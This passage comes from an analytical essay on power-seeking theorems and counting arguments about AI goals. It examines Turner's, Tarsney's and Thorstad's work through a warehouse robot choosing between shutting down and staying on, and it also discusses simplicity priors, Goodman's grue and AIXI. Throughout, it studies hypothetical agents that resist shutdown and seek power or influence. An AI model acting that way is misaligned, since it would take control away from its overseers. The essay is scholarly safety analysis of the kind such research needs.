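The fix seems too easy. Suppose a robot that has shut down could choose which number from 1 to 1,000 to show on its display. With three workplaces, 1,000/1,003 of the arrangements, or about 99.7%, would favour shutting down. Few engineers would think the display made a dangerous robot safe. But if they reject this count, they need some other reason to accept the one that gave 75% for staying on.

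Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this response, but points out that defenders who give it must abandon the kind of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If an agent would treat a thousand dream states much like one shutdown state, we can predict little about what it will do by counting the states on each side.

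A defender of the argument could count similar states only once, but would then have to decide which states are similar. If we merge only the ten sleep modes, the share that favours staying on is 75% again, but the sorting table, the washing bay and the loading dock are also alike in some ways, and merging them too would bring the share down to 50%. We may have a good reason to treat the workplaces differently from the sleep modes. For example, people who build warehouse robots care which job gets done. That reason comes from knowing how the robot gets its goals, and it could justify a different list of states for a robot with another purpose.

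### Does the agent's design fix the list?

Another possible reply is that Dreamland changes the robot's environment, not just its description. A robot with ten sleep modes has choices that a robot with one "off" state lacks, so we should expect different behaviour to be optimal. In the cube factory, by contrast, the same cubes got different probabilities.

Turner defends the list of states along these lines in *MDPs are not subjective*. Critics had said that one state in the model could equally well be a million states that look alike to us. Turner used to agree that the results therefore depend on subjective choices, but now thinks the way we build the agent determines what counts as a state. To train an agent, someone has to decide what information it receives and which commands it can send. Its states might be all possible camera images, for example, or all possible Pac-Man screens. If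 what the agent sees next depends only on the current state and its latest command, these decisions and the workings of the environment determine the whole model.

On this view, we cannot just count Pac-Man's "game over" screen as 5 googolplex different states, because that would be a claim about the information the agent receives. Turner calls this claim "both falsifiable and false". If it were true, designers could write reward functions that distinguish all those endings, and most reward functions would favour immediate death.

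This is a good answer for a particular agent whose design we know. Two people who disagree about the number of "off" states can look at the agent's software to find out who is right. It also answers anyone who uses Dreamland to argue that the theorem contradicts itself. But it does not answer Thorstad's point about simple fixes, because designers really could add Dreamland to an environment.

It is less helpful for predicting what future AI systems will do, since we don't know what information they will receive. Turner accepts that different designs can have different lists. A forecaster should therefore start with beliefs about which designs people will use, then consider which reward functions are likely for each design. That is reasonable, but it replaces the count of all possible goals with evidence about how people build AI systems.

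An agent may also be able to detect differences it doesn't care about. Suppose two companies make the same warehouse robot, but one company's software records which of ten parking bays the robot is in when it shuts down, and the other's records only that it is off. Both robots can make the same movements. With three workplaces, the share of arrangements that favour shutting down is 10/13 for the first robot and 1/4 for the second. The software really does differ, but it doesn't follow that the first robot is more likely to want to shut down, because it may not care which bay it is in.

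### Goals that depend on features

The theorem covers every arrangement of rewards over states, including those in which an agent's reward for one state is unrelated to its reward for another. Turner later argued that this is unrealistic, because people usually base rewards on features they can observe. Pac-Man, for example, gets points for eating dots. If we randomly rearranged these rewards over all possible states of the game, we would usually get a complicated function that nobody would think of writing.

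Turner illustrates goals that depend on features with a small grid where the agent can go left or right. There are two end states on the left and three on the right, so if we give the five end states different rewards, going right is better in 3/5 of the possible arrangements. Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The agent can reach only a triangle on the left, but it can reach a circle or a star on the right. If we give the three shapes different positive rewards, going right is better in four of the six arrangements, so making the reward depend on features increases the majority from 3/5 to 2/3.

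The result is weaker when reward depends on other features. If the robot's reward depends only on whether it is running, there are two rewards to rearrange, and the share of arrangements that favour staying on is 50%, however many states the environment has. Turner gives a similar case, in which rewards for individual states might favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more, but rewards that depend only on being alive or dead are evenly split.

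The theorem can also fail to apply. Suppose the left path ends at (−1, −1) and the right path ends at (1, 1). The reward is ax + by, where x and y are the agent's coordinates and a and b are weights. If a is 2 and b is 1, right is better, and it remains better if we swap the weights. If a is −2 and b is −1, left is better in both arrangements. Since swapping the weights doesn't change which path is better, we can't use it to work out which direction most goals favour. For that, we need to know how often the sum of the weights is positive.

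The same difficulty arises in another of Turner's examples. A designer trains an agent to play the strategy game StarCraft II and rewards it for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. The agent learns to gather any resource with a positive weight, and to throw its resources away if all the weights are negative. Rearranging the weights never changes how many are positive. If we instead assume that each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, then 3/4 of the possible goals favour gathering something when the designer lists two resources, and 1,023/1,024 do when the designer lists ten.

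Turner's general condition requires that whenever a plausible goal favours the smaller set of options, the swaps turn it into another plausible goal that favours the larger set. The condition holds automatically if someone can write rewards for any state, but if only some goals are plausible, we have to find out which ones before we can use the theorem.

### Goals that depend on histories

An agent could also care about how things happen, not just how they end. Suppose the robot first chooses whether to shut down or stay on, and then sends one of four commands. If it is on, each command takes it to a different workplace. If it is off, it can still send a command, but nothing happens. There is one "off" state and there are four "on" states, so if the robot's goals depend only on its final state, 80% of arrangements favour staying on. But if the robot can care about each history, meaning its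 first choice together with its command, there are four "off" histories and four "on" histories, and the share is 50%.

Goals that depend on the sequence of states but not on the commands fall between these two cases. With two commands left, a robot that stays on can pass through its four workplaces in 4 × 4 = 16 sequences, while a robot that shuts down has only one, in which it is always off. The share is therefore 16/17, or about 94%. The table compares these kinds of goals, assuming the robot gives each item on its list a different value.

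| What the robot's goals can depend on | 1 command left | 2 commands left | 10 commands left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is running | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Its final state | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The sequence of states | 80% | about 94% | over 99.9999% |
| The sequence of states and commands | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The robot has the same abilities in every row, and no row uses a uniform prior over utilities, yet the share of goals that favour staying on ranges from half to almost all.

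Turner found the same pattern in a model where an agent changes the pixels of an image one at a time, and one early choice removes all its further control. Instrumental convergence was extremely strong for goals over histories of observations, weaker for goals over states, and absent for goals over histories that include actions. An optimal agent with a random goal of the last kind would tend to appear to twitch at random. Similarly, Gallow gets even odds between any two acts because Gallow's worlds include the act that led to them.

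Goals over observations can easily become goals over actions too. Turner notes that this happens if we include an agent's previous action in its next observation. Suppose the robot's goals depend on video footage of the warehouse, and we install a screen that shows its latest command, even after the robot shuts down. Every sequence of commands now produces different footage. With ten commands left, the screen reduces the share of goals that favour staying on from over 99.9999% to 50%.

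A critic quoted in *MDPs are not subjective* makes a similar point about a student who records every action in a blog that no one reads. If we include the blog in the description of each state, all states have equal power. Turner's reply about the agent's design applies here too, because the agent either can or can't detect a screen or a blog. But it is hard to believe that putting a screen in front of the camera would make a robot so much more willing to shut down. We need to know whether the robot's goals are likely to depend on what the screen shows, and we can't learn that from a longer list of histories. Turner expects the goals people might want to give an agent to have much more structure than random preferences over histories, and thinks this will restore some convergence, perhaps because simpler goals are more likely.

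### Turner's later judgement

Turner and colleagues mentioned other limits in the original paper, including that agents often cannot observe everything relevant to their tasks and that training rarely produces an optimal policy. They expected their main conclusions to generalise, but stated that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumptions that agents are optimal and can observe everything. It relies instead on retargetability, which roughly means that changing an agent's goal, or some other setting, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, suppose our robot with four states accepts any reward of at least 3, and picks at random between the two states that qualify. In 12 of the 24 arrangements, one of those two states is "off", so the robot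 is equally likely to shut down or stay on. In the other 12, both are workplaces, so it stays on. Shutting down is never the more likely result. Relying on retargetability extends the argument to many more kinds of agent, but we still have to decide which outcomes to list and which rearrangements to count.

Turner has since become much more critical of this work. In an early discussion of the theorems, another researcher argued that optimal policies for realistic environments are impossibly complex and that it is misguided to study them to understand real agents. Turner disagreed, but later called this a serious error that had made the research far less useful.

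Turner also thinks that the 2021 paper badly confuses the policy that would collect the most reward with what a trained network tries to do, and that its sequel does so to a lesser extent. The two may differ because, in many modern methods, rewards determine how strongly training changes a neural network. A network rewarded for sorting parcels need not want rewards, or value each state according to the reward function.

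Turner has described the two papers as irrelevant counting arguments, and regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. But Turner still finds the theory beautiful, and thinks the theorems give interesting results about agents that plan with their own utility functions. For such an agent, the list of outcomes would be the one it plans with, so researchers could try to discover the list by studying the agent. They would still need to know which utility functions over that list are likely.

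## What holds under every reasonable measure?

People can disagree about which measure to use and still agree that most of the factory's cubes have edges of at most 1.99 cm. Spreading probability evenly over edge length gives a 99.5% chance that a cube is within this limit, compared with 99.0% for face area and 98.5% for volume. If we spread probability evenly over the edge length raised to the power k, the chance stays above one half for every whole number k from 1 to 138.

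The claim that most goals favour seeking power might also hold under every reasonable measure. We would then not have to choose the right measure, though we would still have to decide which ones are reasonable.

### Three conditions on a random utility function

Tarsney gives a precise answer for utility functions. An agent faces a decision tree where some forks are choices and others are chance events. Every path ends in an outcome from a fixed, finite list. The agent's strategy fixes the probability of each outcome, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Each branch therefore offers a set of lotteries, and the agent takes the branch whose best lottery has the highest expected utility.

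Tarsney then considers an agent whose utility function comes from an unknown probability distribution. The distribution can be anything that meets three conditions:

1. It is symmetric. Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less probable.
2. It is regular. If we treat utility functions as points in a cube with one axis for each outcome, every region with a positive volume has a positive probability, so the distribution rules nothing out.
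3. It is almost surely non-uniform. Utility functions that give every outcome the same number have a total probability of zero, because an agent with no preferences has no real goals.

These conditions don't require the utilities to be independent or evenly spread, so people can disagree a great deal about the distribution and still satisfy them. If we replace every utility with its cube, a regular distribution stays regular and a symmetric one stays symmetric, so the conditions allow for the disagreements about scale that cause the problem in the cube factory example.

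They do not allow for every disagreement about the list of outcomes. Suppose somebody is sure that a robot doesn't care which parking bay it shuts down in. If the list has a separate outcome for each bay, that person gives zero probability to every utility function that rates any two bays differently. Those functions fill almost the whole cube, so that person's distribution isn't regular.

Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between two branches. Convergence towards a branch is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other, strict if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must be true under every distribution that meets the three conditions. If the branches are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

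### When one set of options contains another

On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. In the simplest case, one branch offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. By Proposition 1, convergence towards the larger set is then strict.

Suppose the warehouse robot can shut down now, or stay on and choose later between being off, sorting and cleaning. Staying on is never worse, because the robot can still end up off. It is better under utility functions that rank sorting or cleaning above being off, and regularity gives those functions a positive probability. Under the other utility functions, the robot is indifferent and chooses between shutting down now and staying on with equal probability. If "off" is best for a third of utility functions, the robot stays on with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

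The proof does not use symmetry. Without symmetry, "off" could be best for 99.8% of the probability, and the robot would still stay on 50.1% of the time. Nearly all of that majority comes from robots that are indifferent between staying on and shutting down at once. If they broke ties by doing whatever takes the least effort, 99.8% of robots would shut down at once. Nesting alone guarantees only that no robot will give something up to have fewer options.

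Proposition 2 is stronger. We can picture the lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty of one outcome. Convergence is absolute if the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, so that the larger set extends beyond it in every direction.

For example, suppose a robot can leave the outcome to its manager, who gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. Or it can first gain influence, which lets it raise the probability of any one outcome by 0.1 and lower the other two by 0.05 each. If the robot's utilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, its expected utility is 0.5 if it leaves the outcome to the manager and 0.56 if it gains influence. In general, influence adds 0.15 times the gap between the highest and average utilities. This is positive unless all three utilities are equal, so the result does not require symmetry or regularity.

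Tarsney notes that such an agent will also take some risk to gain power. The robot above would accept up to a 1/6 chance (about 17%) of its worst outcome in return for the influence. A robot with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 would accept up to 23%, and one with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 only 7%. Under every measure, agents will take some risk, but how much depends on which utility functions are common. Tarsney leaves these amounts to future research and suggests that the most interesting question is how often an agent would seek power when success is unlikely and failure would be very bad for it.

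The two propositions also cover some more familiar goals. Free information never removes an option, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and energy may extend an agent's options in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, which makes the convergence thesis easy to establish but uninteresting. Tarsney grants that the two results are elementary, but thinks they are still informative because they show that agents will give up other things to gain power and explain several other convergent goals at once. Tarsney also concedes that real choices will rarely, if ever, have this nested structure, since most actions close off something that other actions leave open.

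### Does a living agent keep every option?

Survival is one of the goals that Tarsney hopes to explain. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it has only one lottery over outcomes left. "With a modicum of idealization", a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. It would then have the destroyed agent's only option, and usually others as well.

Whether this works depends on what the outcomes describe. Suppose they describe only whether the warehouse ends the day sorted, clean or neither. If the robot shuts down, its human colleagues will produce these results with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The probabilities are the same if it stays on and does nothing, so the options after staying on include the only option after shutting down.

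Now suppose each outcome's description also includes whether the robot is still running. There are six outcomes, and shutting down can lead only to the three "off" ones, while staying on can lead only to the three "on" ones. The two sets of lotteries don't overlap, so neither proposition applies. A regular distribution could give 99.9% of its probability to utility functions that rate every "off" outcome above every "on" outcome, and the robot would then almost always shut down. Allowing it to switch itself off later would restore the nesting, but only if the outcome descriptions omit when it switched off.

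The propositions were supposed to hold without any claim about which goals are common. The objection that a typical agent cares about the warehouse, and not about whether it is itself running, may be right, but it depends on such a claim.

Tarsney discusses a similar problem. If agents can care about their own actions, no goal is absolutely convergent, because an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to any action. Tarsney still expects weak and strict convergence to hold, because someone ignorant of an agent's preferences has no reason to think that an aversion to seeking power is more likely than an attraction to it. This appeal to symmetry is plausible, but the first two propositions did not need symmetry.

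Not every finer list weakens the results this much. Suppose we instead split each of the three warehouse outcomes by how a distant coin lands. The robot can still reproduce the results of shutting down, so Proposition 1 still applies. Proposition 2 doesn't, because the robot can't change the chance of heads, so its options don't extend in every direction. An agent that cares only about the coin would gain nothing from influence in the warehouse. But a continuous distribution gives such exact indifference a probability of zero, so little changes in practice. Inclusion still holds when we add details that neither choice affects, but not when we add a record of the choice itself.

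### When one set contains a relabelled copy

With the six outcomes, we can still compare the two branches by swapping each "off" outcome with its "on" counterpart. This turns the lottery that results from shutting down into the one that results from staying on and doing nothing, so the options after staying on include a relabelled copy of the option after shutting down. By Proposition 3, convergence towards a set that contains such a copy is weak.

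An agent is as likely to prefer the copy as the original lotteries, which follows by symmetry from the kind of swap that Turner and colleagues use. Adding more lotteries to the copy can't make that branch less attractive, so the agent is at least as likely to choose it. Tarsney's result covers any utility function over final outcomes, rather than rewards collected step by step.

Tarsney also shows that the extra lotteries may make no difference. Suppose one branch gives "sorted", "clean" and "off" probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other branch offers two lotteries. One swaps the probabilities of "sorted" and "clean", giving 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A robot that prefers sorting takes the first branch, and a robot that prefers cleaning takes the second. Symmetry makes these preferences equally probable, so the two branches are equally likely to be chosen.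 The extra lottery appeals only to robots that would have taken the second branch anyway.

Proposition 4 restores strict convergence when the copy lies in the interior of the larger set. Suppose the second branch starts from the swapped lottery and lets the robot raise the probability of any one outcome by 0.1, at the expense of the other two, as before. Robots that prefer cleaning still take this branch, and so do some that slightly prefer sorting. For example, a robot with utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 loses about 0.017 from the swap but gains 0.045 from the influence. A robot with utilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 loses more than it gains and takes the first branch. Regularity ensures that robots with only a slight preference for sorting have positive probability, which makes the second branch strictly more likely to be chosen than the first.

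| Proposition | The larger set contains | Probability of choosing the larger set | Conditions the proof uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The smaller set | More than 1/2 | Regular |
| 2 | The smaller set, in its interior | 1 | Almost surely non-uniform |
| 3 | A relabelled copy of the smaller set | At least 1/2 | Symmetric |
| 4 | A relabelled copy, in its interior | More than 1/2 | Symmetric and regular |

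The last two results have the same weakness as the theorem about rewards because they treat every outcome on the list alike. If shutting down led to a large enough version of Thorstad's Dreamland, Proposition 3 would give the opposite result.

### Why no ranking by power is complete

Many pairs of branches have neither form of inclusion. Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking can predict which branch a random agent is more likely to choose. The result covers rankings by a numerical measure of power, such as the one Tarsney suggests, which takes the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all the sets.

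Suppose there are four outcomes. One branch gives the agent a veto, which lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other branch gives it a boost, which lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three with 1/6 each.

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
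| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it takes the veto. An agent that is hard to please wants the one good outcome, so it takes the boost. A distribution that meets all three of Tarsney's conditions can put nearly all its probability on agents close to either type. So whichever branch a ranking places higher, some permitted distribution makes agents more likely to choose the other. Ranking the branches equally, as Tarsney's averaging measure does by giving both a power of 31/48, also fails because agents would then have to be equally likely to choose either.

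An agent prefers the veto exactly when its two middle utilities add up to more than its highest and lowest together. This is because the veto is worth (S − lowest)/3 and the boost is worth S/6 + highest/3, where S is the sum of the four utilities.

The probability that the agent takes the veto again depends on the scale we choose for the uniform prior. Suppose we set the highest utility at 1 and the lowest at 0, and draw the two middle ones independently. The agent takes the veto if those two add up to more than 1, which has a probability of 50% under a uniform prior over utility. As before, we could instead describe a utility u by the reliability x that each step of a plan would need, this time with two steps, so that u = x². A uniform prior over x then gives a probability of 1 − π/4, or about 21%, which is the share of a unit square that lies outside a quarter circle of radius 1. If u is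 instead the square root of x, with x still uniform, the probability is 5/6, or about 83%. All three priors can meet Tarsney's conditions if we assign the utilities to outcomes at random and then shrink and shift each utility function by random amounts, which changes no choices.

Tarsney thinks this limitation matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so no other position can be worth more to it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The argument doesn't depend on how common each utility function is, because it relies on absolute power including the options available in every other position, not on symmetry.

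The result does depend on the list of outcomes. Tarsney notes that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. An agent that has seized power cannot bring about an outcome in which it never did so, and it might care about that. Even on a coarse list, an agent may decline to seek power if it already has good prospects or if seeking power has large downsides. Tarsney thinks that convergence may do relatively little to help predict what agents will do in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

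### How far apart can two measures be?

Even where no theorem covers every measure, a claim that holds for a large enough majority of goals under one measure also holds for most goals under any measure that is close enough to it. Suppose a second measure gives every set of goals at most R times the share that the first gives it. If the exceptions to the claim have a share of ε under the first measure, their share under the second is at most Rε, so the claim still holds for most goals if R is below 1/(2ε). For example, if one goal in 1,000 is an exception under the first measure and R is 100, exceptions make up at most 10% of goals under the second.

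When we measure by edge length, 0.5% of the cubes have edges longer than 1.99 cm. If we measure by the kth power of the edge instead, R is k, so the bound guarantees that most cubes have edges of at most 1.99 cm for every k below 100. The true limit on k is somewhat higher.

The same bound applies to the agent that chooses between nine "on" outcomes and one "off" outcome. With uniform priors, "off" is best for 10% of goals. Suppose somebody expects agents to like being off more than uniform priors imply, and gives the utility of "off" a density of 2u instead of 1. The new density is never more than twice the original, so "off" can be best for at most 20% of goals. The exact figure is 2/11, or about 18%.

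The table shows how much disagreement some of the earlier majorities can withstand.

| Claim that most goals favour staying on | Share of exceptions | The majority is safe if R is below |
|---|---|---|
| Two "on" outcomes, one "off" | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Nine "on" outcomes, one "off" | 1/10 | 5 |
| 99 "on" outcomes, one "off" | 1/100 | 50 |
| Sequences of states, ten commands left | about 1 in a million | about 524,000 |

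Small disagreements can multiply, so the last majority may be less secure than it looks. If two people disagree by a factor of up to 2 about the density of each outcome's utility, and the utilities are independent, they can disagree by a factor of up to 2²⁰, more than a million, about whole utility functions over twenty outcomes. But this bound describes the worst case. If we change the density from 1 to 2u for all twenty outcomes, R is 2²⁰, but each outcome is still equally likely to be the best.

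R can also be infinite, as it is in the chord puzzle. A chord's distance d from the centre has density 2d if midpoints are spread evenly and density 1 if distances are. Changing from even distances to even midpoints can at most double the share of any set of chords. Changing the other way multiplies the density by 1/(2d), which has no upper limit near the centre. For example, chords that pass within a thousandth of a radius of the centre have a share of one in a million when midpoints are spread evenly and one in a thousand when distances are. The two shares differ by an even larger factor if we narrow the range further.

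So before we can rely on a large majority, we need a reason to limit R. We could call a measure reasonable only if it stays within a factor of 100 of our own, but someone who starts from a different measure could do the same and get a different collection of reasonable measures.

### Counting the measures

Perhaps we don't need to say which measures are reasonable if nearly all of them agree. This idea came up in May 2026 in comments on the LessWrong post *counting arguments in ai safety*. The post uses the chord puzzle to argue that the share of possible AI goals compatible with human survival depends on how we describe the goals, much as Greenland's apparent size depends on the map projection. A reader replied that friendly goals are a very small fraction of "almost any such sample space" unless we put in a lot of very specific information. The author had already answered an earlier version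 of this point, saying it was "just a counting argument about counting arguments" and open to the same objections.

The point about the word "almost" is right. Saying that almost every measure in a collection agrees requires a measure on the collection itself, whereas saying that every measure agrees only requires specifying the collection.

For example, suppose the utilities of "sorted" and "clean" have uniform priors, and the utility of "off" has a density of kuᵏ⁻¹. When k is 1, this prior is uniform too, and a higher k makes high utilities for "off" more common. The probability that "off" is best is k/(k + 2), so most goals favour staying on exactly when k is below 2. If k can be anything from 1/4 to 4 and we spread probability evenly over k, about 47% of the measures imply that most goals favour staying on. If we instead spread probability evenly over 1/k, which also runs from 1/4 to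 4, the figure is about 93%. Whether most measures favour staying on therefore depends on how we describe the measures.

Shackel made the same objection to averaging over ways of choosing a chord, and later added that appealing to a third level of measures would only start a regress. Averaging also still commits us to a single measure. *Are quantum measurements universal?* proves that choosing a distribution at random and then drawing from it gives the same probabilities as drawing from the average distribution. If we are equally confident that k is 1 and that k is 4, the robot stays on with probability 2/3 or 1/3, which averages to 1/2, and we could have started with a single prior that gives 1/2.

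Different ways of averaging can agree if they share a symmetry, as Sassoli de Bianchi's averages over ways of throwing a stick do. *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox* (Aerts, 2014) uses an earlier version of that method, which averages only over the priors that spread probability evenly across some of the equal cells and give the rest zero. With two cells, there are three such priors, which put all the probability in the first cell, all of it in the second, or half in each. Their average puts half in each cell. But both versions need a physical model to determine which cells are equal, and the reader on LessWrong would need an equivalent for goals.

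The reader also had a better argument, which does not involve counting measures. If ignorance justified even odds that an AI will value human happiness, it would also justify even odds on any other aim, such as spending all its time building anime cat-girls. But Keynes's book shows that several incompatible aims cannot all have a probability of 1/2. If a thousand aims exclude one another, every measure that treats them alike gives each a probability of at most 0.1%.

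The author agreed that even odds would be wrong, but denied that we should treat all aims alike. For example, economic pressures and the culture inside AI companies probably select against an AI that builds cat-girls. The author also made a comparison with biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet a selection process can produce legs without much difficulty.

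The reader's own estimates show how much such a process might matter. Using made-up numbers for illustration, the reader put the chance that a random superintelligent neural network is friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, and the chance after training at perhaps 50%. If both are right, R is at least 5 × 10⁹⁹⁹⁸. The reader accepted that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the distribution, but still thought that the initial count provides some evidence. The author agreed, but said it provides less the further the count is from how people actually train these systems.

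The reader then proposed a bet to show that the author must have some probability in mind. The author would win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and pay one cent if it does not. To make the test fair, the bettors live in a separate world that the AI cannot affect. Anyone who wants to maximise their expected winnings should accept if they think the chance of survival is above about one in 100 billion, so people with very different measures could all take the bet. The author admitted to being unwilling to bet at close to even odds, but more willing as the odds get further from even. Someone who accepted only bets that look good under every measure they take seriously would behave this way.

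## Does weighting goals by simplicity settle the measure?

Where no theorem covers every measure, we can look for a reason to prefer one, and a common proposal is to give simple goals more weight than complicated ones. Arbital restricts its version of the convergence thesis to goals with compact descriptions, and one of its examples suggests why this might help. An agent that wants to make paperclips without using any superconductors will not build superconducting cables, even if they are the best way to carry energy. But describing that goal takes an extra clause, so if goals with longer descriptions count for less, exceptions of this kind do too.

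### From length to weight

To measure the length of a description, we first choose a universal programming language, which is one that can express any computation, and write its programs as strings of bits (zeros and ones). A goal's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its utility function. The goal then gets this weight:

weight = 2^(−K)

Each extra bit of K halves a goal's weight. A goal with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a K of 13 has a weight of 1/8,192, so the simpler goal has eight times the weight.

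There are infinitely many goals, but their weights have a finite total. Suppose no program in the language is the beginning of another, so that a computer reading one bit at a time can detect where each program ends. If we toss a fair coin to choose each bit, any given n-bit program has probability 2^(−n) of coming up. No two programs can come up on the same run of tosses, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Each goal's weight is the probability of its shortest program, so the weights also add up to at most 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the goal's share.

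Equal weights on an infinite list of goals cannot add up to 1. The total is infinite if every goal gets the same positive weight, and zero if every goal gets zero. The LessWrong post *is simplicity truth indicative* concludes that any valid weighting of an infinite list must eventually tail off, but adds that the list can be in any order. Someone could put a goal with a million-bit description first, give it 99% of the weight, and share the remaining 1% among the rest. Only finitely many goals have descriptions shorter than any given length, so nearly all extremely complicated goals must each get very little weight. But this is true of every valid weighting, so it doesn't tell us how to weight the goals we want to compare.

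The simplicity weighting is also very different from the volume measure that gave the warehouse robot a two-thirds share for staying on. It gives all the weight to utility functions that programs can compute. Those functions take up none of the cube's volume, because we can number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, but we cannot number all the points in a cube.

### Changing the language

The length of a description depends on the language. According to the invariance theorem, this dependence has a limit. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a number c such that, for every goal g:

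|K_A(g) − K_B(g)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, written in A, that runs B programs. One exists because A is universal. Putting it in front of the shortest B program for a goal g gives an A program for the same goal, so K_A(g) is at most K_B(g) plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for A, written in B, gives the same bound with A and B swapped. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, which doesn't depend on the goal.

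A goal's weight can therefore change by a factor of at most 2^c. But if one set of goals gains weight while another loses it, the odds between them can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c).

| Largest difference in length, c | Largest change in one goal's weight | Largest change in the odds between two sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 bits | 1,024 times | about a million times |
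| 20 bits | about a million times | about a trillion times |
| 8,000 bits | about 10²⁴⁰⁸ times | about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ times |

Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary computer text take up, and 8,000 bits is the length of a very small interpreter. These are upper limits, and two languages may agree far more closely about the goals that interest us, but even a small c can reverse a comparison.

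Suppose that in language A, goals that favour staying on have 99% of the weight. One of the exceptions is the goal of being off for as long as possible, with a K of 21. In language B, the one-bit program 0 stands for that goal, and every other program is a 1 followed by an A program. B is universal, since it can run every A program with one extra bit. The shortest description of being off shrinks from 21 bits to one, and every other goal's shortest description grows by one bit, so no length changes by more than 20 bits. But the goal of being off now has a weight of 1/2 and all the other weights have halved, so goals that favour staying on can have at most 49.5% of the total.

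Nobody would choose B unless they wanted this result. But we need a reason to exclude B, and we can object that it makes a complicated goal look simple only if we already know which goals are simple.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty about ordinary words in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if no one has and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Should we expect the next one to be green, or grue and therefore blue?

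Whether "green" or "grue" has the simpler definition depends on which words a language treats as basic. Our definition of "grue" mentions observation, so "green" seems simpler to us. But suppose that people grow up with "grue" as a basic word, along with "bleen", which swaps the two colours. We would have to define "green" for them as grue if already observed and bleen if not, so in their language "green" has the longer definition and mentions observation.

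Goals can be grue-like too. A "sortoff" robot wants sorted parcels until its warranty ends and wants to be off afterwards, while an "offsort" robot wants the reverse. In English, always wanting sorted parcels is simpler than either goal. In a language where "sortoff" and "offsort" are basic terms, it is more complex, because it has to be described as wanting sortoff until the warranty ends and offsort afterwards.

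In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) applies Goodman's point to Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting strings of bits. The method gives a higher prior probability to strings that come from shorter programs. After ten zeros, we would like it to predict another zero. In Python, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language, the second program is shorter, so the method may predict a one.

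Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. The priors for two languages differ by at most a constant factor, and enough evidence will outweigh any constant. Neth accepts that the priors converge, but points out that no computer can calculate them exactly and that computable approximations do not always converge.

The reply is also less helpful for goals. Before anyone has built a system, there is no behaviour to observe, so the probabilities depend entirely on the initial weights. Once a sortoff robot is built, it may behave exactly like a robot that always wants sorted parcels until the day its warranty ends. In that case, no number of observations before that day would change the odds between the two goals.

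### What a bad language can do to an ideal agent

An agent that keeps learning may never recover from a bad choice of language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler environments more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. These weights apply to environments rather than goals, but they depend on a language in the same way. (Leike and Hutter speak of universal Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that can run any program.)

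Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They choose the language so that most of the weight, say 99%, goes to an environment that punishes breaking the rule. As long as AIXI does nothing, this environment is indistinguishable from what it would otherwise have expected. After any other action, the environment gives zero reward for ever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, breaking the rule is worth less than 0.01, because only the remaining 1% of the weight allows for any reward afterwards. AIXI therefore does nothing, provided that it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and never finds out that the punishment isn't real.

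Another construction, the indifference prior, is for an AIXI with a lifetime of m steps. If there are two possible actions at each step, every program in the new language starts with m bits, one for each step. A 1 swaps the two actions at that step, and a 0 leaves them alone. All combinations of swaps get equal weight, so every plan has the same expected reward, and AIXI has no reason to prefer one action to another.

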